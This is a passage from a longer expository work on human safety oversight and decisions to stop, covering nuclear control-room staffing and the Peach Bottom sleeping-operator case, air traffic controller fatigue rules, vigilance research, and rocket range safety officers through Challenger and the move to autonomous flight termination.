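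At Three Mile Island, the reactor shut down automatically before anyone could have reached the switch. The operators acted promptly, but they misunderstood the plant's condition, so greater willingness to act would not have helped them.

### The shift technical advisor

After the accident, the NRC required every plant to have a shift technical advisor with a degree in engineering or science, or equivalent education, and special training in how the plant behaves in an accident. The advisor had to be able to reach the control room within ten minutes and had no controls to operate. While the crew worked on a stuck valve or a failed pump, the advisor could check whether the crew's explanation fitted all the instrument readings.

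The example of the supervisor who suspected the valve at Three Mile Island supports the case for such a post. He had the same instruments as the others but had not spent two hours acting on the wrong theory. However, he was also an experienced operator. A young engineer with a degree and little control-room experience might have noticed that the pressure made no sense but found it hard to contradict the people running the plant.

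Since 1985, the NRC has let plants give the advisor's job to one of the senior operators on shift, partly to combine engineering knowledge with operating experience. Each crew then needs one fewer person, and the advisor has more authority. But the advisor was originally meant to stay outside the response, and a senior operator who is directing it can't do that. Plants that combine the roles should probably have the other senior operator take command in an emergency.

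For new plants under Part 53, the eCFR rules require a company to show how engineering expertise will be available to the crew when procedures or training do not cover a situation. The expert must know the plant and hold a relevant degree or a professional engineer's licence. NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* includes guidance on providing this expertise without a dedicated shift technical advisor.

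The industry also rewrote its emergency procedures. At Three Mile Island, the operators had to identify the accident before they could find the right instructions. Crews using the newer procedures start from symptoms, such as falling pressure, and follow steps to keep the core cool before anyone has found the cause.

### Peach Bottom

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down unit 3 of its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Unit 2 was already down for refuelling. The NRC had learned that control-room staff, including licensed operators and their supervisors, had been sleeping or otherwise inattentive on duty for at least five months, particularly on the 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. shift.

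There had been no accident at Peach Bottom, and the automatic protection system was still working. The company could have met the staffing rule on every night that operators slept, because the rule requires only that enough licensed people be in the room. Having several people on shift is supposed to help because one can wake or report another, but the people who should have done so were also asleep or had come to accept the sleeping.

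The NRC's order held that shift supervisors had either known and condoned the behaviour or should have known about it, and that more senior plant managers had failed to correct it. In its plan for restarting the plant, the company itself named four causes:

- Plant managers had led poorly.
- The company had been slow to train replacement operators.
- The station's culture had its roots in coal- and oil-fired plants and in the years before Three Mile Island, and it had not adapted.
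- Managers at headquarters had not recognised how serious the problems were becoming.

The shortage of replacements is the cause most relevant to a rota. When a plant has too few licensed operators, they work more overtime and have little hope of moving to a daytime job. Night work also makes it harder to stay alert, especially when nothing happens, as research on air traffic controllers shows in more detail. Other plants had the same conditions, but their managers were apparently better at noticing and dealing with the effects. At the time, the NRC had only guidelines on working hours, issued in 1982. The present limits date from 2008 and are based partly on those guidelines.

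The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after Three Mile Island to inspect its own members, also blamed the company's senior management and called the plant an embarrassment to the industry. The company's president resigned and its chairman retired. In 1988 the NRC fined the company $1.25 million and also fined individual operators. Before letting the plant run again, the NRC waited for the company to change the management that had tolerated the sleeping operators, not just replace the operators. Unit 2 restarted in the spring of 1989, about two years after the order, with new managers and retrained crews.

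### Whether crews hesitate

At $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses about $960,000 of output for each day it is idle after a trip. The trip also puts mechanical and thermal stress on the plant. But an accident can cost far more. The cleanup at Three Mile Island alone cost about $1 billion. If a false stop costs $2 million and a missed stop costs $1 billion, the earlier formula gives a threshold of 2/1,002, or about 0.2%, so an operator should trip the reactor even when the chance of such an accident is only one in 500.

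Direct evidence that crews wait longer than this is scarce, partly because an operator who delays a trip without causing harm leaves little trace. The clearest case of hesitation over cost involves a different emergency action. On 9 June 1985, Davis-Besse lost all the water supply to its steam generators. The reactor had already tripped, and the procedure called for the crew to cool the core by pumping in water and releasing reactor coolant into the containment building, which would have required a long and costly cleanup. The shift supervisor held off because he expected the normal supply to return, and staff restored it within about 12 minutes, before the core suffered any damage. NRC investigators reported that the operators had been aware of the economic consequences. The supervisor's forecast was correct, so it is hard to tell how much money influenced him.

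Performance statistics could also discourage scrams. The NRC rates plants partly on their number of unplanned scrams, including those that operators trigger by hand. Around 2000 the industry objected that this might make operators reluctant to use the switch. The NRC tested a different measure but kept counting manual scrams. The average number of scrams per reactor has fallen from several a year in the early 1980s to less than one. Better maintenance and equipment probably explain most of the fall, but reluctance to use the switch would also lower the number, so the fall is poor evidence of whether crews have become more reluctant.

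Utilities try to settle the question before the shift begins by writing procedures that list conditions requiring a manual trip, such as a pressure or water level that the crew cannot keep from reaching the automatic limit. As with OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the operator then does not have to defend a personal judgement. Crews rehearse these trips in the simulator, where instructors can criticise an operator for waiting too long even if the plant would have recovered.

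After 2010, the NRC and the industry agreed on a common description of safety culture. For situations that no procedure covers, it asks staff to establish that an action is "safe in order to proceed, rather than unsafe in order to stop." An operator who doesn't understand what the plant is doing should therefore shut it down, without having to prove that it is dangerous. Whether she does so on a winter evening, when electricity prices are high, probably depends on what happened to the last colleague who shut down a reactor that turned out to be fine. Similar production pressure affected crews on offshore oil platforms, who had no comparable federal staffing rules.

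## Air traffic control at night

While the operators at Peach Bottom slept, the automatic protection system could still have tripped the reactor. A control tower has no equivalent, so if the only controller on duty falls asleep, pilots who call the tower get no answer.

Most US airports handle little traffic between about 11 p.m. and 6 a.m., so few controllers work the midnight shift, and one person often does work that several share during the day. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which employs most of the country's controllers, has studied their fatigue since at least the 1970s but has been slow to change their schedules.

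### The 2-2-1 schedule

Many controllers who work nights follow the 2-2-1, or "rattler", schedule of two evening shifts, two day shifts and a midnight shift. The National Academies study *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025) gives a typical example. The table is based on eight-hour shifts.

| Day | Shift | Time off afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1:30 p.m. to 9:30 p.m. | 16 hours |
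| 2 | 1:30 p.m. to 9:30 p.m. | 9.5 hours |
| 3 | 7 a.m. to 3 p.m. | 16 hours |
| 4 | 7 a.m. to 3 p.m. | 8 hours |
| 4 to 5 | 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. | about 80 hours |

The controller works a full 40-hour week in less than 90 hours and then has more than three days off. The schedule also spreads the night work, so that each controller does one midnight shift a week rather than a month of them at a time. These are the usual explanations for its popularity, but an FAA survey of more than 4,000 controllers in 1999 and 2000 casts some doubt on how popular it was. Those on the schedule complained most about the short gaps between shifts, and the most common preference was to stay on one shift for weeks or months before changing.

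The schedule shortens sleep because shifts start earlier as the week goes on. On the fourth day the controller must sleep in the late afternoon, when most people find it hard to, and the eight hours off must also cover two commutes and a meal.

A NASA study completed in 2012 surveyed 3,268 controllers and monitored the sleep and alertness of more than 200 at 30 facilities. *Assessing Fatigue Risk in FAA Air Traffic Operations* (2024), a report three sleep scientists wrote for the FAA, gives the main results. Controllers slept an average of 3.25 hours between a day shift and a midnight shift on the same date, and 5.4 hours before shifts that began before 8 a.m. In the survey, 61% said they had caught themselves about to doze off at work in the past year. The figure was not much higher among those who regularly worked midnight shifts, at 70%, so early mornings and overtime probably matter too.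 About 18% reported an operational event, such as letting two aircraft get too close, and 56% of that group thought fatigue had contributed.

Some of the FAA's earlier studies found the 2-2-1 no worse than the alternatives, but those alternatives, such as five midnight shifts in a row, were also exhausting.

### Reagan National, March 2011

On the night of 22 March 2011 a supervisor was working alone in the tower at Reagan National Airport, just outside Washington. Shortly after midnight, an American Airlines crew called him and got no reply. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and RecallCheck's *Aviation Event #5753* reproduces its record.

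The crew broke off their approach. A controller at the regional facility that guides aircraft towards the airport tried the direct telephone line to the tower, and his own supervisor tried an ordinary one. The regional controller told the crew that in 2007 a Reagan National controller had locked himself out of the tower and pilots had landed without him. The crew decided to land without the tower too and were on the ground by 12:18 a.m. A United Airlines crew landed about eight minutes later, and nobody was hurt. The tower supervisor answered the radio at 12:28, roughly 24 minutes after the first unanswered call.

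His colleagues were slow to suspect that he was asleep. The regional supervisor thought an equipment fault was more likely so early in the shift, and nobody had trained him for losing contact with a major tower. The sleeping man woke up at about the time airport staff agreed to send emergency responders to the tower.

The supervisor was on his fourth midnight shift in a row. He had gone to bed at about 10 the previous morning, struggled to fall asleep, and woken for good at about 1:30 p.m. He tried to nap before work, but one of his children was ill. He told investigators that he felt "beat, worn out", which was normal for him by the fourth night. The NTSB attributed his loss of consciousness to lack of sleep, successive midnight shifts and the way the FAA scheduled controllers. Supervisors at Reagan National had worked the midnight shift alone since 2002, in week-long blocks about once a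 month.

The supervisor had nearly 16 hours off between shifts, more than the FAA has required in any rest rule since, and he was not working the 2-2-1 schedule. He still couldn't sleep enough, because his time off fell in the daytime and he had a family at home.

### The rules that followed

Reagan National had a second controller on the midnight shift from 24 March. Three weeks later, a controller in Reno, Nevada, slept for about 16 minutes while a medical flight carrying a patient was trying to land. The FAA then added a second controller to the midnight shift at 27 towers that had been using only one, according to the Department of Transportation's *The FAA Announces Additional Staffing at 27 Control Towers*.

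The same announcement describes two lapses that happened even though more than one controller was on duty. At Boeing Field in Seattle, a controller fell asleep on a morning shift while two others were handling aircraft. In Lubbock, Texas, two controllers on a midnight shift failed to hand over a departing aircraft, and the regional centre had to call repeatedly before reaching them.

The FAA also raised the minimum time between shifts from eight hours to nine and stopped controllers from switching into an unscheduled midnight shift after a day off, International Airport Review reported. A working group of FAA and union representatives had recommended the extra hour but expected only a "slight improvement" on midnight shifts, according to HeraldNet's *FAA gives tired controllers an extra hour to rest*. The group had also recommended letting controllers sleep during breaks, but Transportation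 Secretary Ray LaHood refused. "On my watch, controllers will not be paid to take naps," he said, in a report reposted by Newser, which noted that Germany and Japan provided sleeping rooms. The president of the controllers' union said the FAA's measures had "barely scratched the surface" (MPR News' *FAA falls short on plan to aid fatigued workers* (2011)).

The ban on lone night duty did not last in full. In April 2014 the FAA again allowed it in some circumstances, PBS reported.

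The FAA's Washington district told its towers to make a communications check with the regional facility every half hour, a less publicised measure that may have been better value. A 24-minute lapse that begins at a random moment has an 80% chance (24 in 30) of including a check. The check costs almost nothing and doesn't rely on tired controllers recognising that they are tired, but it works only if the person at the other end knows what to do when nobody answers.

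### The 2024 panel and the new rest rules

After a run of near-collisions and press reports of exhausted controllers, the FAA asked the three sleep scientists to review its schedules. They found that the 2-2-1 was still common. Of the 21,118 midnight shifts worked in January 2024, 69% began on the same day the controller had finished a day shift.

They also found that facilities sometimes broke the existing rules. In the first ten weeks of the year, 442 shifts began after less than eight hours off, 192 of them after less than four. The scientists warned that these data needed checking. One controller worked all 70 days, almost entirely at night, apparently without breaking any rule.

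The panel's account of midnight shifts also suggests that the two-controller rule is weaker than it sounds. The two controllers often agree to take turns, with one resting for a long stretch while the other does all the work. FAA rules forbid this for at least the first 90 minutes of the shift, but after that each may work alone for hours. If one calls in sick, the other may get no proper break and may be unable to declare himself unfit because nobody can replace him.

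The panel urged the FAA to eliminate the 2-2-1 schedule. The FAA (2024) responded by ordering ten hours off between shifts and twelve before a midnight shift. In July it agreed with the union to require twelve hours off after one as well, and the new rest periods took effect in January 2025.

The twelve-hour rule makes the traditional 2-2-1 almost unworkable. A controller who starts a night shift at 11 p.m. must finish the day shift by 11 a.m., which means starting that eight-hour shift at 3 a.m. But a longer daytime break does not guarantee sleep, as the supervisor at Reagan National found.

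Fatigue rules also have to be enforced. According to the National Academies, the FAA found more than 4,000 violations of its fatigue rules in published schedules for 2024. The scheduling software that most facilities used did not prevent most kinds of violation. The FAA had bought a more capable program in 2010, but after years of testing and union objections, it dropped plans to install the program everywhere.

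### Overtime and the staffing dispute

Between 2010 and 2024, the number of full-time-equivalent controllers fell by 13% while traffic grew by 4%. Annual overtime rose by 126 hours per controller, to about four times its earlier level. The National Academies found that a shortage of staff explained only part of this increase, because overtime also rose at facilities that met their staffing targets. The tower in Columbus, Ohio, rostered 27 controllers on Mondays, although the FAA's software recommended 18. Staff there complained of compulsory six-day weeks with "nothing to do" on the overtime days.

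The National Academies could not determine whether low staffing had made flying less safe, partly because the FAA had not opened its data to outside researchers. The controllers' union, NATCA (2025), rejected the staffing model behind the study and said that the FAA was about 3,800 controllers short. The union has an interest in more hiring, and the FAA in a lower staffing target.

Shortly after 11:30 p.m. on 22 March 2026, a controller at LaGuardia Airport in New York cleared a regional jet to land and then cleared a fire truck to cross the same runway. The collision killed both pilots. By August the FAA was moving to dismiss two controllers who had allegedly left work early that night, according to Human Resources Director's *Air traffic controllers allegedly left work early before deadly crash, face firing* (2026). Investigators have not determined whether their absence contributed to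 the crash. Some veteran controllers said that supervisors had for years let overworked staff leave early, which would mean that the roster did not reliably show how many people were in the tower.

In April 2026 the FAA had nearly 11,000 controllers and another 4,000 in training. In May it cut its full-staffing target from about 14,600 to 12,563, arguing that better scheduling could close the remaining gap. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA, NATCA Agree To 2.8% Controller Pay Increase* that an October agreement with the union introduced time tracking and local scheduling guidelines based on expected traffic. Ryan does not mention the 2-2-1 schedule, which the FAA and the union had planned to phase out in 2026.

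### Shift length and successive nights

Studies of controllers provide much evidence on sleep but much less on accidents, which are too rare to compare between schedules. Researchers have had to use industrial injuries instead. *Shift work, safety and productivity* (Folkard and Tucker, 2003) pooled studies of workplaces where the hazards were about the same on every shift. *Modeling the Impact of the Components of Long Work Hours on Injuries and "Accidents"* (Folkard and Lombardi, 2006) produced similar estimates for shift length.

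| Comparison | Increase in risk |
|---|---|
| Afternoon shift, compared with morning | 18% |
| Night shift, compared with morning | 30% |
| Second night in a row, compared with the first | 6% |
| Third night | 17% |
| Fourth night | 36% |
| 10-hour shift, compared with 8-hour | 13% |
| 12-hour shift, compared with 8-hour | about 28% |

A later meta-analysis, *Updating the "Risk Index"* (Fischer et al., 2017), put the increase for night shifts at 36%. The figures for successive nights come from only a handful of studies, and all of these figures come mainly from people doing physical work. Folkard and Tucker also found that injuries during a night shift peaked in the second hour and then mostly declined, with a slight rise between 3 and 4 a.m. The decline may be because people do less in the small hours, so it doesn't show that someone watching a screen is safest at dawn.

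Twelve-hour shifts give staff more days off and need fewer handovers. In *The Shift Length Experiment* (2011), Amendola and colleagues randomly assigned 275 police officers in Detroit and Arlington, Texas, to shifts of 8, 10 or 12 hours for six months. Officers on 10-hour shifts slept about half an hour longer per night than those on 8-hour shifts and worked much less overtime. Those on 12-hour shifts reported being sleepier and less alert at work than the 8-hour group. Performance on tests did not differ significantly between the groups, though a trial of this size could easily miss a modest difference.

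Shorter shifts can also backfire if the employer doesn't hire more people. Landrigan and colleagues (2020) compared schedules for junior doctors in six paediatric intensive care units. Doctors on a schedule without 24-hour shifts made serious errors more often, 97 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79. They also had more patients each, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for that.

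The evidence favours shifts of 8 to 10 hours and no more than two or three nights in a row. It is fairly strong against working a fourth consecutive night, but weaker on whether shifts should last 8 hours or 10.

### Why attention fades

Well-rested people also get worse over time at watching for rare events. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators searching for submarines missed more of them as a watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a blank clock face with a pointer that moved one step every second. Twelve times in each half hour, the pointer jumped two steps, and the person watching had to press a key when it did. In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), he reported that people missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the fourth, so most of the decline happened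 within the first hour.

Psychologists long blamed boredom for the decline in people's performance during long monitoring tasks. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argued in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* that people find these tasks demanding and become worn out. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, separated the decline into three parts: people become more reluctant to report a signal, less able to distinguish it from the background, and more likely to stop paying attention for a moment. Better displays would help people distinguish signals but would do little about lapses in attention.

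Mackworth's jumps came every couple of minutes on average, more often than most emergencies do. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner studied rarer signals in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). They asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Some of this is sensible. With the earlier costs C for a false stop and L for a missed one, suppose that a fraction p of signals are real. A particular piece of evidence justifies raising the alarm if it is more than

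(C/L) × (1 − p)/p

times as likely to appear in a real emergency as in a harmless situation. At p = 50% this is C/L. At p = 1% it is 99 times as much, so people are right to demand stronger evidence when real signals are rare. But if a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the two effects cancel, and any evidence that points towards danger is enough. People seem to adjust readily to rarity, which they experience all day, and less readily to the cost of a disaster they have never seen.

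Carelessness also causes some of the misses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that in an easy search, most of the extra misses disappeared when people could correct a hasty answer. Van Wert and colleagues (2009) allowed corrections in a harder search that resembled luggage screening, and many of the misses remained. Wolfe and colleagues (2013) found the same weakness in newly trained airport screeners, so training does not remove it.

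### What helps

Breaks have the most consistent support. Mackworth's volunteers kept up their initial performance when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. Tucker, Folkard and Macdonald (2003) found that at a car plant where people worked for two hours between breaks, the risk of injury was about twice as high in the last half hour as in the first. US controllers work for at most two hours before a break. That limit may be too long for a quiet night, and the FAA panel suggested studying whether it should vary with the time of day.

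Naps help too. In an FAA experiment, Della Rocco and colleagues (2000) had 60 controllers work three early mornings and then a midnight shift, with a two-hour nap, a 45-minute nap or no nap during the midnight shift. Both naps improved performance, and the longer one helped more. Signal and colleagues (2009) gave 28 New Zealand controllers 40 minutes to nap during real night shifts. The controllers slept poorly, and for only about 18 minutes on average, but they were more alert and reacted faster towards the end of the shift.

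People are groggy when they wake up. The supervisor at Reagan National struggled to speak for three or four minutes. A controller needs time to recover after a nap, and somebody else has to cover the position until then. In 2010 the joint working group recommended breaks of two and a half hours on midnight shifts, which is long enough for a nap and recovery. The FAA now permits long breaks for "recuperative rest" but, at the time of the panel's report, still prohibited sleep whenever a controller had assigned duties. The panel thought this wording might discourage controllers from sleeping on breaks at all.

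Test signals give staff more targets to find when real ones are rare. Airport X-ray machines insert images of fictional weapons into pictures of real bags, then show the screener whether she caught them. In laboratory experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of searching with many targets and immediate feedback reduced misses in the periods that followed, when targets were rare. People also raised more false alarms, which is acceptable when a second look at a bag takes a minute but less so when each alarm halts something expensive. The tests also have to resemble real threats, or staff will learn to tell them apart.

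A second controller helps less than expected, because both work the same dull night shift and each may rely on the other. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) found that people checked an automated system less often when they knew a partner was checking it too, which cancelled much of the benefit of adding the partner. A better reason to have a second controller is that one can rest while the other works, or take over if the other falls ill.

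### Handover

Studies have repeatedly found that controllers' errors cluster in the first half hour after they take over a position. This is partly because a controller who works for an hour at a time spends half of it in the first half hour. But a controller who has just taken over also lacks the mental picture of the traffic that the previous controller has built up.

The best evidence that a better handover reduces errors comes from hospitals. Starmer and colleagues (2014) introduced a handover scheme called I-PASS at nine hospitals. The outgoing doctor says how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what remains to be done and explains what to do if things go wrong. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm to patients by 30%, and the handovers took no longer. The study compared the hospitals before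 and after the change, without a control group, so other improvements may have contributed. Three of the nine hospitals saw no significant fall in errors.

Controllers in the United States have a similar routine:

1. The incoming controller watches the position and reads the current information.
2. The outgoing controller briefs her from a checklist, and she asks questions.
3. She states that she has taken over.
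4. The outgoing controller checks that nothing is missing and stays for a while if she needs help.

A handover of this kind transfers information about the traffic but is a poor test of whether the person taking over is fit to work. On the night of the Reagan National incident, the evening supervisor noticed no sign of fatigue in the man who later fell asleep, despite talking to him for about half an hour from a few feet away and then completing a normal briefing with him. Another controller, who talked to him until about 11 p.m., thought he looked and sounded perfectly normal, but he was asleep an hour later.

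## Range safety officers at rocket launches

A range safety officer follows a rocket for about ten minutes, from lift-off until it reaches orbit, and must destroy it if it threatens people on the ground. The officer works for the range, the organisation that runs the launch site and its tracking stations, but the rocket usually belongs to someone else.

The US Air Force took on this job at Cape Canaveral with the first launch there in 1950, according to *Moonport*, NASA's official history of the Apollo launch sites. The Space Force, which split off from the Air Force in 2019, now runs the range and calls the person in this job the mission flight control officer. Since 2017, onboard software has taken over the decision on a growing number of rockets.

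### Limits drawn before launch

The officer does not have to work out during the flight how much danger is too much. An instruction from Space Systems Command (2022), which runs the Space Force's ranges in Florida and California, describes the preparation for a government launch.

1. The range's safety office works out the rocket's planned path, how sharply it could turn if it malfunctioned, and where the debris could fall.
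2. The office draws destruct lines on a map to keep debris away from populated areas.
3. It writes the mission rules, which set out when to end the flight. The launch customer may ask for a special rule, but the safety office has to approve it.
4. The range commander or a delegate approves the rules.
5. The safety office clears the launch after approving the flight plan, the ground safety measures and the destruct system.

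Wind and small differences between engines keep rockets from following their planned paths exactly. In the Apollo years, NASA's engineers assured the range that a normally working rocket had a 99.73% chance of staying inside its flight corridor, so about 1 in 370 would stray outside it by chance. Suppose that 5% of rockets malfunction and leave the corridor. Of 10,000 launches, 500 would leave it because of a malfunction and about 26 by chance, so about 95% of the rockets outside the corridor would be faulty.

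Destroying a faulty rocket also loses little, because it would probably have failed to deliver its payload anyway. In the earlier formula, C is small and L may include harm to a crowded town, so the threshold for a stop is very low. A reactor operator, by contrast, may shut down a plant that could have run safely for months.

### From the countdown to the destruct command

Before launch, the officer checks the tracking and command equipment and can hold the countdown if the equipment doesn't meet requirements. Shortly before the launch of Artemis II, NASA's crewed flight around the Moon in April 2026, engineers found a fault that would have prevented anyone on the ground from sending a destruct signal. According to KTVU's *Artemis II* (2026), NASA said the launch "would be no-go" without assurance that the system would work. Engineers fixed the fault in about 15 minutes.

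During the flight, the officer watches the rocket's impact point, the place where it would come down if its engines stopped at that moment. A display shows this point on a map with the destruct lines and updates at least ten times a second. The officer also has live video, reports from observers around the launch pad, and two timers to use as stopwatches.

The mission rules should cover three situations in particular:

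- Reliable data show that the rocket has broken a safety limit, usually because its impact point has crossed a destruct line.
- The rocket has crossed no line, but it is flying so erratically that the officer judges it too dangerous to continue.
- Nobody knows how the rocket is performing, and it could still break a safety limit.

The rule for a rocket of unknown performance can work much like a default stop. The safety office calculates in advance how long a rocket could fly untracked before it might endanger anyone. The stopwatches are presumably used in part to time this. Once that time runs out, an officer whose screens have gone blank can end the flight without evidence that the rocket has gone off course.

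According to *Moonport*, the destruct command in the Apollo years consisted of two signals. The officer's first signal shut down the engines and armed the explosives. After a built-in delay, the second set off small charges that ruptured the fuel tanks, so the propellants burned up before the wreckage reached the ground. Under the current rules, the officer's commands take precedence over all others, and the range's transmitter must keep the rocket's receivers locked on to its signal whenever the receivers are active and the explosives are connected.

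The officer stays on duty if the launch fails on the pad. After an aborted launch, when nobody is sure of the rocket's condition, the range assumes it could lift off without warning. The destruct system stays ready until safety staff confirm that the rocket is no longer set up to launch.

### Who the officer answers to

The officer answers directly to the range commander or the commander's representative and does not need the customer's permission to end a flight. Nobody may listen in on the officer's voice circuits without approval from the range's chief of safety. The stated purpose is to prevent leaks, but the rule also makes it harder for a customer to interfere.

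This isolates the safety officer organisationally from the customer, but not from all pressure to launch, because the commander is responsible for running launches as well as for safety. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*, the commander of the Florida range, General Stephen Purdy, recalls that the range used to refuse anything difficult, which was workable when it had only four or five launches a year. He wanted to launch far more often. Fixed criteria give an officer some protection from such a commander, who would have to weaken them openly before the launch and record any waiver in writing.

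*Safety Officers and "Oversight"* (Henry Spencer, 1987) quotes a story from a magazine article, told by G. Harry Stine, a former safety officer at the White Sands missile range in New Mexico. One night Stine warned an influential scientist that high winds would carry his unguided rocket off the range, and said he would destroy it as soon as it cleared the tower. The scientist needed the data and feared going over budget, so he launched anyway. Stine destroyed the rocket. The next morning the commanding officer asked what had happened, Stine told him, and nobody raised the matter again.

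According to Stine, nobody could overrule or punish a safety officer, but the commander would transfer one who made too many unsafe calls. This is one man's account of his own firmness, in an article arguing against safety committees, so it is weak evidence of how ranges usually behaved. The policy still seems good, because an officer who knows the commander will judge her on her whole record has little to fear from a single false stop.

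NASA's dispute with the Air Force over Apollo is better documented. In March 1962, NASA's centre in Houston asked to leave destruct charges out of the Apollo spacecraft. Its engineers did not want astronauts carrying explosives to the Moon, where a stray signal might set them off, and the astronauts led the opposition. The Air Force refused, and a 1963 agreement between NASA and the Pentagon confirmed its authority to require destruct systems on NASA's rockets. NASA also objected to the weight, since a 120-pound system would require another 1,700 pounds of thrust. The Air Force granted a waiver in 1964.

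NASA got its way only after more than two years of studies and meetings, but this was still four years before anyone flew in an Apollo spacecraft. Any argument about a stop should take place long before anyone might have to order one.

The range safety officer was less independent on space shuttle launches, because the decision to destroy the vehicle depended partly on the mission's own staff. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the officer could destroy a shuttle if it crossed the agreed limits and was out of control, but the flight director in Houston judged whether it was out of control. NASA had also agreed the criteria with the range. Keeping destruct charges on board was controversial because, after the first four flights, the crew had no ejection seats and could not escape.

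Neither the commission's account of range safety nor the one in *Moonport* mentions a rule against these officers meeting astronauts. The story that ranges kept them apart, so that friendship would not make the officers hesitate, is therefore best treated as an anecdote. Air Force representatives did meet staff from Houston, sitting with them from October 1963 on a committee to settle Apollo's range safety rules.

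### Independent channels

An officer with full authority can still fail if the tracking data are wrong or the command does not reach the rocket. The range must therefore track each rocket through at least two independent chains of equipment, from the tracking source to the officer's display. The tracking sources must be electrically, mechanically and structurally separate, so that one cannot affect the other. The range also has its own command link to the rocket, and in the Apollo years each powered stage carried two receivers for it.

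Suppose that each of two channels fails on 1% of launches. If the failures are unrelated, both channels fail together on

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 0.01% of launches. Now add a shared cause, such as a bug in software that both channels use, which disables both on 0.5% of launches. The chance of losing both becomes

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0051,

or about 0.5%, which is roughly 50 times higher. A third channel with the same bug would hardly help, because the bug alone would still disable all three on 0.5% of launches.

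Space Systems Command requires a 99.9% probability that at least one tracking chain keeps working for as long as the range is responsible for the rocket. The two unrelated channels in the example would meet this standard easily, but the two with the shared bug would fail five times as often as it allows. The rules therefore call for protection against a single undiscovered software fault that could leave the officer unable to follow the rocket. If both sources of tracking data arrive by radio from the rocket itself, the range also needs two separate sets of receiving equipment on the ground.

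Separate equipment does not help when the same mistaken assumption lies behind all of it, as the range discovered in 1986.

### Challenger

On 28 January 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died. Its two solid-fuel boosters flew out of the fireball with their engines still burning. About two hours later, the range safety officer, Major Gerald Bieringer, wrote a statement of what he had done, which the commission that investigated the accident quotes.

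About 76 seconds into the flight, Bieringer's two sources for the impact point diverged sharply, and both readings began jumping around wildly. At about the same time, he heard that the vehicle had exploded and saw the explosion on a video monitor. Everything seemed to have been destroyed, and he was about to recommend doing nothing when he noticed a booster flying steadily towards the corner of the screen. He thought it might endanger land or shipping, and recommended to the senior range safety officer that they destroy it. Bieringer sent the arming command, waited about ten seconds, and sent the command to fire at about 110 seconds, some 34 seconds after the first sign of trouble.

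NASA's studies had indicated that boosters would tumble if they separated early, which would have let the range predict where they would fall. The range safety rules relied on this finding, which was wrong. The two tracking displays didn't help either, presumably because both were following a single vehicle and it had broken into many pieces. The commission concluded that Bieringer would not have sent the commands without the live television pictures.

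A camera was useful because it worked differently from the tracking displays and did not depend on a prediction of what a loose booster would do. A third tracking display might well have failed in the same way as the first two. Bieringer's judgement also mattered, because he was ready to abandon his first conclusion within seconds.

The shuttle's destruct system could not destroy one component and spare another. The commission asked NASA and the Air Force to consider removing the charges from the external fuel tank, but said the boosters clearly needed some kind of destruct system.

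### Why software replaced the officer

Range safety was partly automated before the present systems. Uncrewed rockets such as the Atlas carried both an automatic destruct system and one that an officer could command, according to Patrick Space Force Base's *Shuttle safety and security are paramount*. The shuttle's orbiter, which carried the crew, had no automatic system. After the boosters separated, the astronauts were responsible for shutting down the engines if the shuttle threatened a populated area.

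By 2000, the Air Force wanted to know whether a fully autonomous, GPS-based system was feasible and worth the money, and the National Research Council's *Streamlining Space Launch Range Safety* (2000) examined the question. The first launch with such a system from either the Florida or the California range was on 19 February 2017, when SpaceX sent supplies to the International Space Station (45th Space Wing, *45th SW supports SpaceX's CRS-10 launch*).

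The system moves the officer's task on board the rocket. Before launch, staff load the mission rules as a data file. During the flight, a computer checks readings from the rocket's sensors against those rules. If the rocket breaks a rule, the computer ends the flight without needing a command from the ground, either by setting off explosives or by other means, such as cutting the engines.

The range's published reasons for the change concern cost and speed much more than mistakes by officers. Its equipment was ageing, and it had fewer people to handle more launches (Herman, *Air Force Eastern Range innovates, expedites access to space*). Purdy estimated that a launch with a human officer needed about 16 range systems, compared with about five for an autonomous one. Setting up the extra equipment for each launch took time, salt air corroded it, and animals chewed through the wires. The Space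 Force expected to free 13 people once every rocket had the new system.

The Space Force has required autonomous systems on all new rockets since 2025, but Artemis II flew on an older design without one. Mainly for this reason, the range needed around 28 people at its consoles for that launch instead of the usual four or five, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Space Force Is Supporting NASA's Artemis II Mission*.

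### The rules now

Commercial launches also need a licence from the FAA. Its rules let a company protect the public from a disastrous failure by equipping the rocket with a system to end the flight, showing that a failure would do little harm without one, or showing that the rocket is reliable enough.

The required quality of the system depends on a figure called conditional expected casualties, the average number of casualties if a particular failure occurs. Slides from the FAA (2021) give the thresholds for each phase of a flight:

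| Expected casualties if the failure occurs | System required |
|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 failures | Highly reliable, the traditional standard |
| More than 1 in 1,000 failures | Safety-critical, which can be less expensive |

A company flying over open ocean can therefore use a cheaper system than one flying near a city. The calculation assumes that the failure has already happened, so a company cannot justify a weaker system by arguing that its rocket rarely fails.

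People still do a great deal of work, mostly before or after the flight. They analyse the risks, write the rules, check the data file, and keep ships and aircraft out of danger areas. Once staff finish the final checks, nobody may change the approved ground monitoring system without the safety office's agreement. After the flight, engineers study the recorded data to see whether the system worked properly.

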